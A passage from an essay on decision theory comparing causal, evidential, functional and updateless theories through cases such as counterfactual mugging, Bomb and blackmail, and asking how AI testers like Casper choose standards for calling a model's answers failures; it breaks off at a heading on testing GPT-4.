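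That loss comes from a false belief about how many muggers are honest. A follower of CDT who buys forged lottery tickets makes the same kind of mistake, but nobody concludes that she should stop maximising expected value. If the updateless agent corrected her belief, she would stop incurring these losses and would still pay when she met an honest mugger.

The liar is, however, harder to detect than the forger. A ticket buyer finds out when her ticket fails to pay, but the liar's victim has no draw to wait for, because by his account the $10,000 was due only on heads. She would have to learn that none of the other people he dealt with had received $10,000, when about half of those willing to pay should have if he were honest.

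Higher stakes make it harder to justify believing that Omega's offer is real. When commenters imagined Omega asking the agent to commit 15 murders instead of paying $100, one objected that she is more likely to have gone insane than to have received such an offer. An agent who refuses for that reason can still be updateless.

### What agents who update give up

Paying is easier to defend in a problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city in exchange for $1,000, which she would withdraw there. The driver can't enforce the deal after they arrive but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

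Once in the city, a follower of CDT has nothing to gain by paying. A follower of EDT already knows that she is safe, so paying would only be news that she is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there. The average costs of the two policies are:

- Paying on arrival: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.
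- Keeping the money: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

An agent who updates therefore does $979,010 worse on average. She gives up the same amount in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes if the predictor is equally accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the two problems equivalent and wonder why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that this is because death in the desert is more vivid than an empty box, and because refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life.

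The driver, unlike Omega, profits from people who pay. She could ask for nearly $990,000, and an updateless agent would still agree. That is a hard bargain, but both sides gain from it, and by the time the agent reaches the cash machine, she has already received what she is paying for. An agent who pays Omega is paying for something she would have received if the coin had landed differently. For that reason, someone could reasonably pay the driver and refuse Omega, though an updateless agent would not make that distinction.

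A symmetrical version of the mugging removes this difference. However the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other result. An updateless agent gains $9,900 either way, while a follower of CDT refuses and gets nothing. This is a strong reason to care about what one would have done, but it doesn't show that one has to stop updating. A follower of EDT who expects to make the same choice on heads and on tails will also pay, because her choice now is evidence about the other one. The symmetrical version also doesn't settle Nesov's original case, where the person who pays is never the person who gets the prize.

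Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on how well agents do overall. They say everyone would be glad to hear that their daughter follows functional decision theory (FDT), because she will get more of what she wants. They find it strange that the correct theory of rationality might be one that loving parents would hide from their children. Causal decision theorists can agree that they would be glad, because they already distinguish between having a beneficial disposition and acting rationally.

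### The bomb in the left-hand box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case, Bomb, in which an agent who keeps to the best policy loses her life, not just $100. She must take one of two open boxes. Left is free and Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent to predict her choice, then put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right and left it empty if the prediction was Left. The predictor erred only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. The agent can see a bomb in Left, and she learns from a note that the predictor expected her to take Right. If she takes Left, she will burn slowly to death. She is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect and no further predictions to influence.

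Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. MacAskill says a follower of FDT takes Left. If her procedure's output were "Left", the simulation would also have produced "Left", the box would be empty and she would save $100. If her life is worth $1,000,000, a policy of taking Left costs her far less than a cent on average. This recommendation depends on an extremely reliable predictor. At the same valuation, FDT recommends paying if the predictor errs more than once in 10,000 times.

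MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring her should choose the one that brings the most. He expects the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world, and answers that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

The usual defence is that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. According to *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, in all but one of a trillion trillion situations the predictor correctly expects such a person to take Left, and she keeps both her life and her $100. The paper quotes a commenter who compares the objection to pointing at people who boarded a plane that crashed. On this view, the agent did nothing foolish by taking Left, just as the crash victims did nothing foolish by boarding.

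The comparison is incomplete because the agent can still take the other box, whereas the passengers can't get off the plane. She doesn't need to estimate how often people like her see a bomb, because she is looking at one. A defender of FDT has to say that she should act on the odds that held before she looked, which is what the two sides disagree about. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right in Newcomb's problem if the prediction and the choice depend on the same procedure. MacAskill could grant that assumption in Bomb, where he stipulates a simulation, and still deny that it gives her a reason to take the box with the bomb.

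MacAskill also doesn't say what the *simulated* agent saw, and the best policy depends on that. The table gives each policy's average cost, including the chance of death for policies that risk it.

| Policy | Simulation sees a bomb in Left | Simulation sees an empty Left |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | death, once in 10²⁴ times | death, once in 10²⁴ times |
| Take Left only if it is empty | about $100 | $100, once in 10²⁴ times |
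| Always take Right | $100 | $100 |

If the simulation sees an empty box, an updateless agent should take Left only when Left is empty. The simulation then takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves the box empty, and if a bomb does appear by mistake, the agent can pay $100 and live. In this version she and MacAskill agree. The objection applies when the simulation sees a bomb too, because then the agent's willingness to take Left despite the bomb keeps the predictor from putting one there.

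Guaranteed Payoffs has awkward results too, since it forbids leaving $1,000 beside a visible million or paying the driver once in the city. Someone who accepts it as a constraint on every rational choice has to say that a rational hitchhiker who can't commit in advance to paying will probably die. Bomb is still the more awkward case for most people, because the agent gives up her life to follow a policy whose benefit is $100. But no one exploits her, since the predictor is dead and nobody profits from her death.

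### A one-dollar ruin and a miserable family

Schwarz's blackmail case, in which a follower of FDT accepts ruin when paying a dollar once would prevent it, raises the same problem with an ordinary villain. Its force depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. In Mechanical Blackmail, where the demand is $1,000 and the damage $1,000,000, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who wrongly targets 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, so a follower of FDT refuses even with the letter in her hand. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and she would pay. (They print the second rate as 0.011%, evidently a slip.)

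If ruin in Schwarz's case also costs $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay the dollar only when the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. So a follower of FDT will very rarely ruin herself in this way, but when she does, she could have avoided it for a dollar, and her refusal can't deter anyone in future.

In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, a defender of FDT argued that the blackmail case is impossible with a perfect predictor, because nobody would blackmail a person who was going to refuse. Schwarz replied that his predictors make mistakes. He agrees that selfish followers of FDT often do better than selfish followers of CDT on average across a population, but he prefers to compare them within each decision problem, however they got into it. By that measure, the follower of CDT does better in his examples, because she pays the blackmailer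 the dollar and takes both transparent boxes.

His other main example, Procreation, is meant to show that a follower of FDT can do worse even without a villain. A man is deciding whether to have children, who he is certain would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", his father might well have had none, and the man would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he is miserable. A follower of CDT in his position stays childless and happy, since he has already been born.

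The same commenter objected that the chain of ancestors can't go back forever. If every ancestor followed FDT and had children only to secure his own existence, the first would have had no reason to have children. The commenter also thought that if the father only probably made the same choice, FDT still does better because it makes the man more likely to exist. Schwarz replied that he can't find even a statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here. To find one, it seems we would have to average in people who were never born and count their missing lives as losses. Among people who exist and face the choice, those who stay childless are better off.

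Procreation also differs from the blackmail case because the father never made a prediction about his son, whereas the blackmailer studied the particular victim. FDT links the father's and son's choices only because both men follow FDT. An updateless agent who considered only his own policy would have no reason to think it affected whether his father had children. The case therefore counts more against FDT's broad notion of dependence than against updatelessness.

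Schwarz thinks agents could get most of FDT's advantages while still following CDT if we changed what they want. If a blackmail victim is so proud that she would rather be ruined than pay, refusing is her best option under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. A hitchhiker who minds breaking a promise more than losing $1,000 can sincerely promise to pay and get her lift. Schwarz says he would design an agent for a world like ours to follow CDT and care what happens to others. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. If a blackmailer targets the proud victim by mistake, she loses as much money as a follower of FDT would, but Schwarz can call her refusal rational because she wanted her revenge more than her reputation.

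### What does a decision procedure control?

Whether FDT recommends these losses depends on which events vary with the output of the agent's procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave that question open. The answer seems clear in Bomb, because the predictor ran a simulation, but it is less clear in most other cases.

MacAskill points out that a predictor can do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two, the predictor could just ask people where they come from. MacAskill argues that FDT would most naturally treat this correlation as a mere statistical regularity, like the one in the smoking lesion problem, and recommend two-boxing. If Omega predicted behaviour in the same way, a follower of FDT would keep her $100, even though Omega's predictions might be just as accurate. The driver in the desert is a harder case,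 because she detects lies and may know nothing about how hitchhikers decide. But a hitchhiker can only make an honest promise if she correctly predicts what she will do in the city, so what the driver detects may depend on the hitchhiker's decision procedure.

Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing when the predictor relies on such regularities. MacAskill replies that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to come from the predictor's method. He also thinks any boundary between the two kinds of prediction will be arbitrary. We can imagine a series of mechanisms that starts with a simple lesion and gradually becomes more like a person who studies the agent. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would have to switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

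MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which procedure a physical system is running. Imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means there what it means here, the two machines compute different things, but if it means the opposite, they compute the same thing in different notation. MacAskill says our interpretation of the predictor's simulation is arbitrary in the same way, so FDT would recommend one box on one interpretation and two on another. I think this argument is insufficient as it stands, because in practice nobody doubts that two ordinary calculators are both adding. But it shows that FDT needs a theory of when two systems compute the same thing, and its defenders have not supplied one.

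Another problem Schwarz raises is how much else changes when we imagine FDT giving a different output. Suppose FDT recommends one act in this problem and another act in a different problem. If we can't hold the second recommendation fixed while imagining a change in the first, FDT could tell an agent to do something now because of the benefits of doing something else on another occasion.

A defender of FDT could avoid some embarrassing cases by reading "same procedure" narrowly. The choice of the man in Procreation might then be independent of his father's, since no two people reason in exactly the same way. But FDT would also lose many of its successes, because Newcomb's predictor and the blackmailer rarely have an exact model of the agent. A wide reading keeps those successes but brings back the strange losses. Until somebody specifies which reading FDT uses, it is often unclear whether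 a follower of FDT would lose money in a given case, let alone whether that would be a fault.

However, clarifying FDT would not settle how to judge the bomb and mugger cases. An agent who follows updateless EDT needs no theory of procedures, because she asks only which policy would have been the best news beforehand. She still gives Omega the $100 and, if the simulation sees what she sees, still takes the box with the bomb.

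### Which probabilities should an updateless agent use?

People who find updateless reasoning attractive also have doubts about it, mostly about which probabilities to use when comparing policies. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose a magic box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Payers can expect (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusers can expect p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

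One reader replied that once Omega is standing in front of the agent, his existence is certain and No-mega's is still far-fetched. But an updateless agent isn't supposed to change her policy because Omega turned up. She has to compare how likely each of them was beforehand, and No-mega can reward her policy of refusing even if she never meets Omega. For most people, both probabilities are little more than guesses. Whether she pays the $100 may therefore depend on how likely she thought No-mega was before Omega appeared.

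The agent also needs to know which of her beliefs to set aside. The verdict can depend on how far back she goes, and there may never have been a time when she knew about Omega's scheme but not about the coin. It is also unclear whether she should trust her earlier self, who may have been ignorant or badly mistaken about other things. Demski, who has worked on updatelessness for years, has suggested that the whole approach may be doomed.

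Some of the disagreement may only be about words. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating such choices as cooperation with one's past self, separate from decision theory proper, and claims that the practical recommendations stay exactly the same. A causalist could then pay the driver out of loyalty to her past self, who was dying in the desert, while still holding that CDT is the right theory of choice. This makes the payment less puzzling, but it doesn't settle how far the loyalty should go. Many people who would give up $1,000 for their past self would not burn to death to save that self $100.

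The problem gets worse if Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. Suppose he asks for $100 because the digit is odd, and says that if it had been even, he would have given $10,000 to anyone with a policy of paying. Before anybody calculates the digit, even odds seem reasonable, and a policy of paying looks worth $4,950, as it did with the coin. But the digit could never have been even, so an agent who sets aside what she has learned about it is giving weight to an impossible outcome. If she may set aside one digit of pi, it is hard to say why she should keep the rest of her arithmetic, which she needs to work out what any policy is worth.

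## Is there a neutral standard of exploitability?

Paying the counterfactual mugger looks like a good bet before the coin lands and a sure loss afterwards. The other disputes also depend on what one chooses to count. The table shows how five contested choices fare under six standards. "Disputed" means that causal and evidential expected value give opposite answers.

| Choice | Poorer on average than rivals | Voluntary loss | Guaranteed loss | Fails precommitment standard | Fails act-time standard | Another party profits |
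|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing | Yes | No | No | Yes before the prediction, disputed after it | Disputed | No |
| Buying in the Adversarial Offer | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes before the prediction, disputed after it | Disputed | Yes |
| Paying the XOR letter | Yes among all households, no among recipients | Disputed | Disputed | Yes before the letter, disputed after it | Disputed | Yes |
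| Paying the mugger | No over both coin results, yes on tails | No before the toss, yes after it | No before the toss, yes after it | No before the toss, yes after it | Yes | No |
| Refusing the mugger | Yes over both coin results, no on tails | No | No | Yes before the toss, no after it | No | No |

Everyone agrees that two-boxers and buyers in the Adversarial Offer end up poorer on average, although causalists deny that this reflects badly on them. In the letter and mugger cases, who ends up poorer depends on whose results are averaged. People who would pay the letter writer do worse than refusers across all households, but far better among those who receive a letter. People who would pay the mugger do better than refusers on average over both results of the toss, but those who see tails end up $100 behind.

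By the seller's estimate, a buyer in the Adversarial Offer should expect to lose $0.25, which would make his purchase a voluntary loss. By his own causal estimate before he buys, he should expect to gain at least $0.50. Someone who pays the letter writer certainly loses $1,000, so the disagreement in her case is about what would have happened if she had refused. On the causal view she could have kept the money and lost nothing, while on the evidential view refusing would have meant termites. Paying the mugger $100 is a certain and avoidable loss once the coin has landed tails, but before the toss the $100 is the price of a policy that wins $10,000 on heads.

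The last column is undisputed because it only records who makes money. But one side's profit doesn't show that the other side made a mistake. For example, the driver in the desert profits from a passenger who is glad to get the lift.

### The date and the formula

The precommitment standard is incomplete unless it specifies when the agent commits. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor examines a follower of CDT at noon, and that she can sign a binding contract about how many boxes to take. If she signs at 11 a.m., her choice of contract will affect the prediction, so she commits to one box. If she signs at 1 p.m., she can no longer affect the prediction, so she commits to both boxes, which gets her $1,000 more whatever he predicted.

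Moving the time from which we judge the choice by two hours has reversed CDT's recommendation. A critic who says that two-boxing fails the precommitment standard therefore has to explain why we should judge it from eleven o'clock.

The act-time standard evaluates a choice at the moment it is made, but it doesn't specify how to weight the possible backgrounds. With CDT's weights, Pr(K), two-boxing passes and paying the letter writer fails. With EDT's weights, Pr(K | A), two-boxing fails and paying passes. FDT's weights favour neither two-boxing nor paying. Using the act-time standard to decide between CDT and EDT therefore requires first choosing one of their formulas, which is what the two sides disagree about.

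The formula doesn't matter in the mugger's case, since CDT and EDT both advise against paying. But the standard still assumes that the agent should use everything she knows, and an updateless agent rejects that assumption.

Choosing an early date removes some disagreements between causalists and evidentialists. At eleven o'clock, both give the same advice about Newcomb's problem, because signing the contract both causes the prediction and is evidence of it. They disagree about the twin prisoner's dilemma whatever the date.

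### Counting only fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares look for common ground by counting only fair problems, where the payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do in that problem, not on which theory she uses to decide. A problem is unfair if a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT, or pays people for what they would do in some other problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons.

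Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win every unfair problem. They think FDT does at least as well as its rivals on every fair one, as long as the agent's beliefs are accurate. They admit that fairness still needs a precise definition.

All five choices in the table come from problems that are fair in this sense. The letter writer, for example, considers only whether the house has termites and whether its owner would pay. Restricting the contest to fair problems therefore settles none of the disputed entries. We would still have to decide whether to average over households or over recipients.

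Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that no theory can go unbeaten even in problems that seem fair. Take any theory and call it XDT. An agent may choose one of two boxes, but not both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent knows all this. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, which leaves three possibilities:

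- XDT permits only the transparent box. Then the opaque box holds $2,000, and a rival theory that recommends it earns its followers $1,000 more.
- XDT permits only the opaque box. Then that box is empty, and a rival that recommends the transparent box earns its followers $1,000 more.
- XDT permits either box. Then the opaque box is empty. Followers of a rival that always recommends the transparent box never do worse than followers of XDT, and they do better whenever a follower of XDT takes the opaque box.

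In the last case, a follower of XDT may happen to take the transparent box and do as well as anyone, but XDT doesn't require her to take it. If we amend XDT to require this, Skalse can build a new problem around the amended theory. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's initial beliefs, he can also write those beliefs into the rule for filling the box.

FDT does poorly in the problem designed around it. If FDT's output were "opaque", the opaque box would be empty, so FDT assigns that option a value of $0 and "transparent" a value of $1,000. A follower of FDT therefore takes the transparent box and gets $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.

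A different difficulty for CDT is that it has no consistent recommendation for an agent who can work out what it recommends. If CDT permits only the transparent box, she can infer that the opaque box holds $2,000, and CDT then requires her to take the opaque box. If it permits the opaque box, she can infer that this box is empty, and CDT then forbids her to take it. The same problem arises for any theory that obeys MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle, because she can always deduce what each box contains. Skalse's assumption that a theory always permits something therefore matters a great deal. As he notes, it already excludes theories that require a ratifiable choice, since some problems offer none.

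It is hard to say what is unfair about Skalse's problem. An agent can win it by taking the box that XDT forbids. The organizer can set it up without knowing which theory she follows or predicting her choice. He only has to work out what XDT permits, which must be possible if people can follow it. What she gets depends only on which box she takes, and everybody faces the same boxes with the same contents, so Joyce's reply to one-boxers, that they started in a better situation, doesn't help here.

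Yudkowsky and Soares had already noticed a similar game, in which an agent loses if she acts as a copy of an FDT follower would. They think this game is unfair to FDT and would rather compare how FDT's followers do in it with how CDT's followers do in the matching game, where the copy follows CDT. In Skalse's problem, that comparison would suit FDT well, because no theory can earn its own followers more than $1,000 in the problem built around it. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know a principled, general way to match up such games.

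Another reply is that followers of XDT and of its rival aren't facing the same decision. Skalse distinguishes three ways two decisions can be the same. They are physically equivalent if the same acts lead to the same results, experientially equivalent if the agents have observed the same things, and epistemically equivalent if the agents give every proposition the same probability. The two followers' decisions are physically and experientially equivalent. But if each follower knows which theory she follows, the two give different probabilities to what they will find if they take a particular box. If only epistemically equivalent decisions count as the same, XDT has not done worse than its rival in the same decision.

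This reply also removes many of the comparisons that critics of CDT rely on. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer and a two-boxer who know their own theories also have different beliefs about the opaque box, so we couldn't compare their winnings either. This would be especially awkward for FDT's defenders because, as Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares assume an FDT agent is certain that she follows FDT. She would then never face the same decision as a two-boxer who knows he follows CDT.

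Skalse also considers the reply that XDT gives the right advice even though its followers end up poorer. They get $1,000 if XDT recommends the transparent box, and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But it would be odd to say that the rival's followers are wrong to take the $2,000. If they aren't wrong, what is rational depends on which theory a person already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying the two agents face different problems. The reply also involves evaluating XDT by imagining that its output had been different, which is how FDT evaluates an act, and a causalist has no reason to accept that method as neutral.

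### Imposing a theory on everyone

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) treats the disagreement as one about how to design an experiment. A pharmacist testing a drug varies the treatment, controls for other influences and measures the effect. Greene wants decision theorists to do the same in thought experiments, where the results follow from the description of the problem. To keep false beliefs from affecting the results, he stipulates that the agent's probabilities match the objective chances.

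The results depend on what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If she varies the decision theory, people whose theory recommends taking one box usually get $1,000,000 in both versions. An evidentialist can vary the act without holding the prediction fixed, in which case one-boxing does better with an opaque box and two-boxing does better with a transparent one.

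Greene favours varying the theory. He finds it odd to think that being rational could hold anyone back among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. This approach also gives a clear answer when someone offers the agent in Death in Damascus a truly random coin for $1. Half of those who base their choice on the coin survive, and nearly all the others die, so we want a theory that recommends paying. The case for paying is less clear if we vary only the act, because travelling to Aleppo on the coin's result has the same causal consequences as travelling there without it, apart from the lost dollar.

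A causalist can accept all these results and still say that Greene should have varied the agent's act instead of the agent's theory. By the time the agent faces the boxes, the prediction has been made, and choosing a different theory can no longer influence it.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also compares theories, but with an explicit formula. He complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He defines it from the viewpoint of a policymaker who can make a whole population adopt a theory d, perhaps through education, and wants the highest average utility. This average is E(U(d)), where U(d) is the utility a person would get if an outside intervention set her decision theory to d.

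He calculates it with a set of equations called a structural model. Each variable, such as an act or a prediction, is a function of its causes and an error term, which stands for the influences the model leaves out. An agent is one combination of error terms, and a population is a distribution over these combinations. To impose a theory on everyone, he replaces the equation for people's decision theory with d and recalculates the variables that depend on it.

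Sjölander defines three theories in this language:

- A follower of EDT picks the act whose takers have the highest average utility, E(U | A = a).
- A follower of CDT picks the act that would give the population the highest average utility if everyone took it, E(U(a)).
- A follower of Sjölander's new "personal decision theory" (PDT) picks the act that would give her the highest expected utility herself.

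He proves that PDT does at least as well as any other theory by his metric, given two assumptions. Suppose that smoking is better for 60% of people and abstaining is better for the other 40%, and that everyone gets a utility of 1 from her better option and 0 from the other. If everyone follows his version of CDT, they all smoke because smoking is better on average, and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT, each person takes her better option and the average is 1. The general proof uses the same idea that when every person takes the act that is best for her, no other set of choices can raise the average.

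One assumption is that people have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to consider. A follower of CDT needs to know only the population averages, but a follower of PDT needs to know what each act would bring her personally, which leaves her with no uncertainty. PDT's advantage in the smoking example therefore comes from better information, not from a better way of handling uncertainty.

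As most philosophers understand it, causal decision theory (CDT) already uses the agent's own probabilities about her situation, so a follower with the same knowledge would make the same choice. Sjölander suspects that some authors meant CDT in this personal sense, though he found no clear statement of it. He adds that it makes little sense to separate causal from evidential utility for a single agent, because in his model an act brings her the same utility whether she chooses it or someone imposes it.

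The other assumption is that a theory affects people's utility only through what they do. It fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor reacts to their decision theory, so the proof that PDT is best doesn't apply there. Sjölander instead calculates the averages directly. Write x for the $1,000 and z for the $1,000,000. Everyone takes both boxes under CDT and PDT, and everyone takes one under EDT if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-boxing prediction. Then

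E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = x − zΔ,

so CDT does better only if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the predictor detects people's reasoning with 99% accuracy, Δ is 0.98 and EDT wins by $979,000. If he goes by age and sex, which a new decision theory wouldn't change, Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000.

The second predictor might have been as accurate as the first before the policymaker changed everyone's decision theory. After the change, people choose differently but his predictions stay the same, so he may become much less accurate. An evidentialist can object that these people no longer face the accurate predictor that Newcomb's problem describes.

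Sjölander gives PDT the same average as CDT by assuming that theories that give the same advice lead to the same predictions. He also shows that a theory that randomly recommends both boxes some of the time can beat all three. For example, if the predictor leaves the million for anyone who is more likely than not to take one box, someone who takes both boxes 49% of the time averages $1,000,490, while a follower of EDT who always takes one box gets $1,000,000.

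The metric is clear, and a policymaker could use it. But when Δ is large, her choice of theory affects the predictions, so she is like someone signing a contract at eleven o'clock. A causalist can advise her to teach people to take one box and still take both boxes himself at one o'clock. If we extended the metric to the other cases, it would favour refusing the letter writer and paying the mugger. Those are the updateless answers, and they follow from judging a theory by its results across everyone who might have faced the choice. Sjölander himself says that the right metric depends on the perspective one takes.

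### Counting only avoidable losses

Oesterheld and Conitzer's standard, voluntary loss, doesn't involve comparing agents with richer people. Two-boxers and those who refuse the mugger don't count as exploited under it, since neither gives up anything they had. But the standard still depends on how one calculates expected losses and on what would have happened if the agent had refused, as the disputed entries for the Adversarial Offer and the letter show.

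A stricter version avoids both questions. It counts a loss only if the agent loses money however the uncertain facts turn out and another option was certain to cost her nothing. None of the five choices in the table meets both conditions if we count every outcome that was possible at the start. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer may find $3 in his box, and someone who pays the mugger wins on heads. Someone who pays the letter writer always loses money, but refusing may also cost her money, because her house may have termites.

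Three other cases do qualify: the causalist who pays to cancel Tuesday's sale, the causalist who smokes and bets in the lesion version of the insurance problem, and Sleeping Beauty when she follows EDT in the coloured rooms. Each agent could have refused everything and lost nothing, and the loss remains whichever date or formula is chosen.

Even so, these count as mistakes only if choices made at different times are judged together. *Winning isn't enough*, a LessWrong essay by AI safety researchers, mentions a view that rejects judging them together, the "time-slice rationality" that Brian Hedden defended in 2015. On this view, a person on Monday and the same person on Tuesday are separate decision makers, and Tuesday's self has no duty to protect Monday's self from a sure loss. This resembles Schwarz's view that an agent should treat her later acts like somebody else's, and it too has trouble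 with the two-day offer, where both selves rank the plans in the same order.

The stricter standard also leaves too much open to identify a correct theory. *Winning isn't enough* argues that avoiding sure losses tells people little about what to do. Its example is an agent with a set of probability estimates instead of one. She can use a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality to find which plans are permissible given that set, then choose among them on other grounds, such as a moral rule. She avoids sure losses even though she has no single expected value for each plan.

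In the discussion below the essay, a reader asked whether she would still be safe if she applied the rule afresh at every step. The reply was that she would probably act inconsistently over time. To prevent that, she would also have to rule out any plan that looked worse from her earlier point of view, so avoiding a sure loss can require giving some weight to her past judgments.

Updateless CDT and updateless EDT can both meet the stricter standard, yet they disagree about whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself.

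### Is choosing a metric as hard as choosing a theory?

Oesterheld has suggested that settling on a metric is probably as hard as settling on a decision theory, and that plausible metrics can fairly easily be matched to plausible theories. The proposals above support this. Comparing the average winnings of people who take each act gives EDT's advice. Measuring how much each act adds to what was already there gives CDT's, and asking which policy would have been best to choose before anyone saw anything gives that of an updateless theory. A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* adapts a computer science term to joke that defining winning is "decision-theory-complete", meaning that anyone who could define it precisely would already have had to solve decision theory.

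This also applies to judgements that seem too obvious to need a metric. Many people feel that someone who refuses to pay the letter writer has "won". *Winning isn't enough* suggests that this feeling is an intuition about the right act, which people mistake for an objective measure. The intuition is not an argument against an evidentialist who doesn't share it.

Anti-realists go further and hold that there is no fact about which theory is correct. They think "Which theory does better?" can mean several different questions. One is what would happen if a miracle made a predicted one-boxer take both boxes. She would gain $1,000, because the million would already be there. Another is which people actually go home richer, and the answer is those who take one box. A third is what a programmer should build, which depends on how the predictor examines the program. Anti-realists think nothing remains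 to argue about once the question is specified. They compare the debate to arguing over the best programming language, rather than over the structure of benzene.

They also doubt that our ordinary idea of a choice applies in Newcomb's problem. A person falling from a skyscraper would do best to float down, but recommending that doesn't count in a theory's favor. If a predictor is certain to be right, acting against its prediction is as impossible as floating. This argument is much weaker for the Adversarial Offer, where the seller's predictions are wrong a quarter of the time.

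A realist can answer that people once classified materials in many rough ways, with no obvious reason to expect a best one, until modern chemistry supplied it. Probability theory and game theory suggest that the study of decisions can make similar progress. But chemists could test a classification by what it helped them predict and make. To test decision theories similarly, we would have to say what we want them for, and an anti-realist has no objection to that.

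*Winning isn't enough* doesn't take a side on realism. It draws a comparison with ethics, where people who doubt there are moral facts can still reflect on which principles they find most compelling. Even without a neutral metric, we can ask how much each standard assumes.

The act-time standard is the least neutral, because applying it to CDT and EDT requires using one of their formulas. Under the precommitment standard, we can avoid choosing between the formulas in Newcomb's problem, but only by assuming that the agent commits early. Comparisons of average wealth use neither formula, but we still have to decide whom to compare and explain why a causalist should care about the result.

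The strict version of the avoidable-loss standard assumes the least. It requires only that money stands for something the agent wants and that we may judge her choices together. It also gives us a reason to reject a decision rule without already preferring a rival. But orthodox CDT and orthodox EDT both fail it, CDT in the two-day offer and EDT in the coloured rooms, so it gives us no reason to prefer one over the other.

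## How have testers of AI models applied these labels?

Anyone who marks an AI model's answer to one of these problems as a mistake has to choose a standard first. Casper chose his openly. In the paper with the lesion version of the insurance problem, he argues that even a superintelligent system could have lasting blind spots in how it makes decisions. He calls such a weakness an Achilles heel and gives it four properties:

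- It can enter a system through design or training.
- It stays in the system over time.
- It causes failures in unusual situations.
- It does little or no harm in typical situations.

This definition doesn't determine which decisions are failures. Casper notes that people disagree about which behaviour is optimal for a decision theory, and says he will use a single criterion, which is what a utility maximizer would want to precommit to.

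Casper's list of failures depends on the criterion he uses. His version of the counterfactual mugging lowers the stakes to $1 and $10, but a policy of paying still has a higher expected value before the coin toss. He therefore lists refusing as a failure of CDT, although he describes refusing as "the optimal action". A critic of updateless reasoning could keep his four properties and list paying instead, because training could produce a system that hands over a dollar for nothing, and the habit could last while almost never mattering in ordinary use.

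The table shows how two other standards judge the behaviour that Casper counts as failures. "Disputed" means that causalists and evidentialists disagree.

| Behaviour | Does it fail the act-time standard? | Is it a sure loss the agent could have avoided? |
|---|---|---|
| Not smoking in the smoking lesion problem | Disputed | No |
| Paying the XOR blackmailer | Disputed | Disputed |
| Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem | Disputed | No |
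| Playing a rigged two-box game | Disputed | Yes |
| Smoking and betting in the insurance problem | Disputed | Yes |
| Taking both transparent boxes | No | No |
| Refusing the counterfactual mugger | No | No |

The rigged game resembles the Adversarial Offer. A predictor who is never wrong puts a $1 debt in the box it expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. A follower of CDT always finds a box that looks worth taking, so she keeps playing and loses $1 every round. The phrase "obviously irrational decisions" in Casper's abstract fairly describes playing this game, but not keeping a dollar when Omega asks for it.

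Like any precommitment standard, Casper's criterion must also specify a time. He observes that in Newcomb's problem, an agent following CDT would rewrite its own source code to stop following CDT, but only before the predictor read the code.

### An informal test of GPT-4

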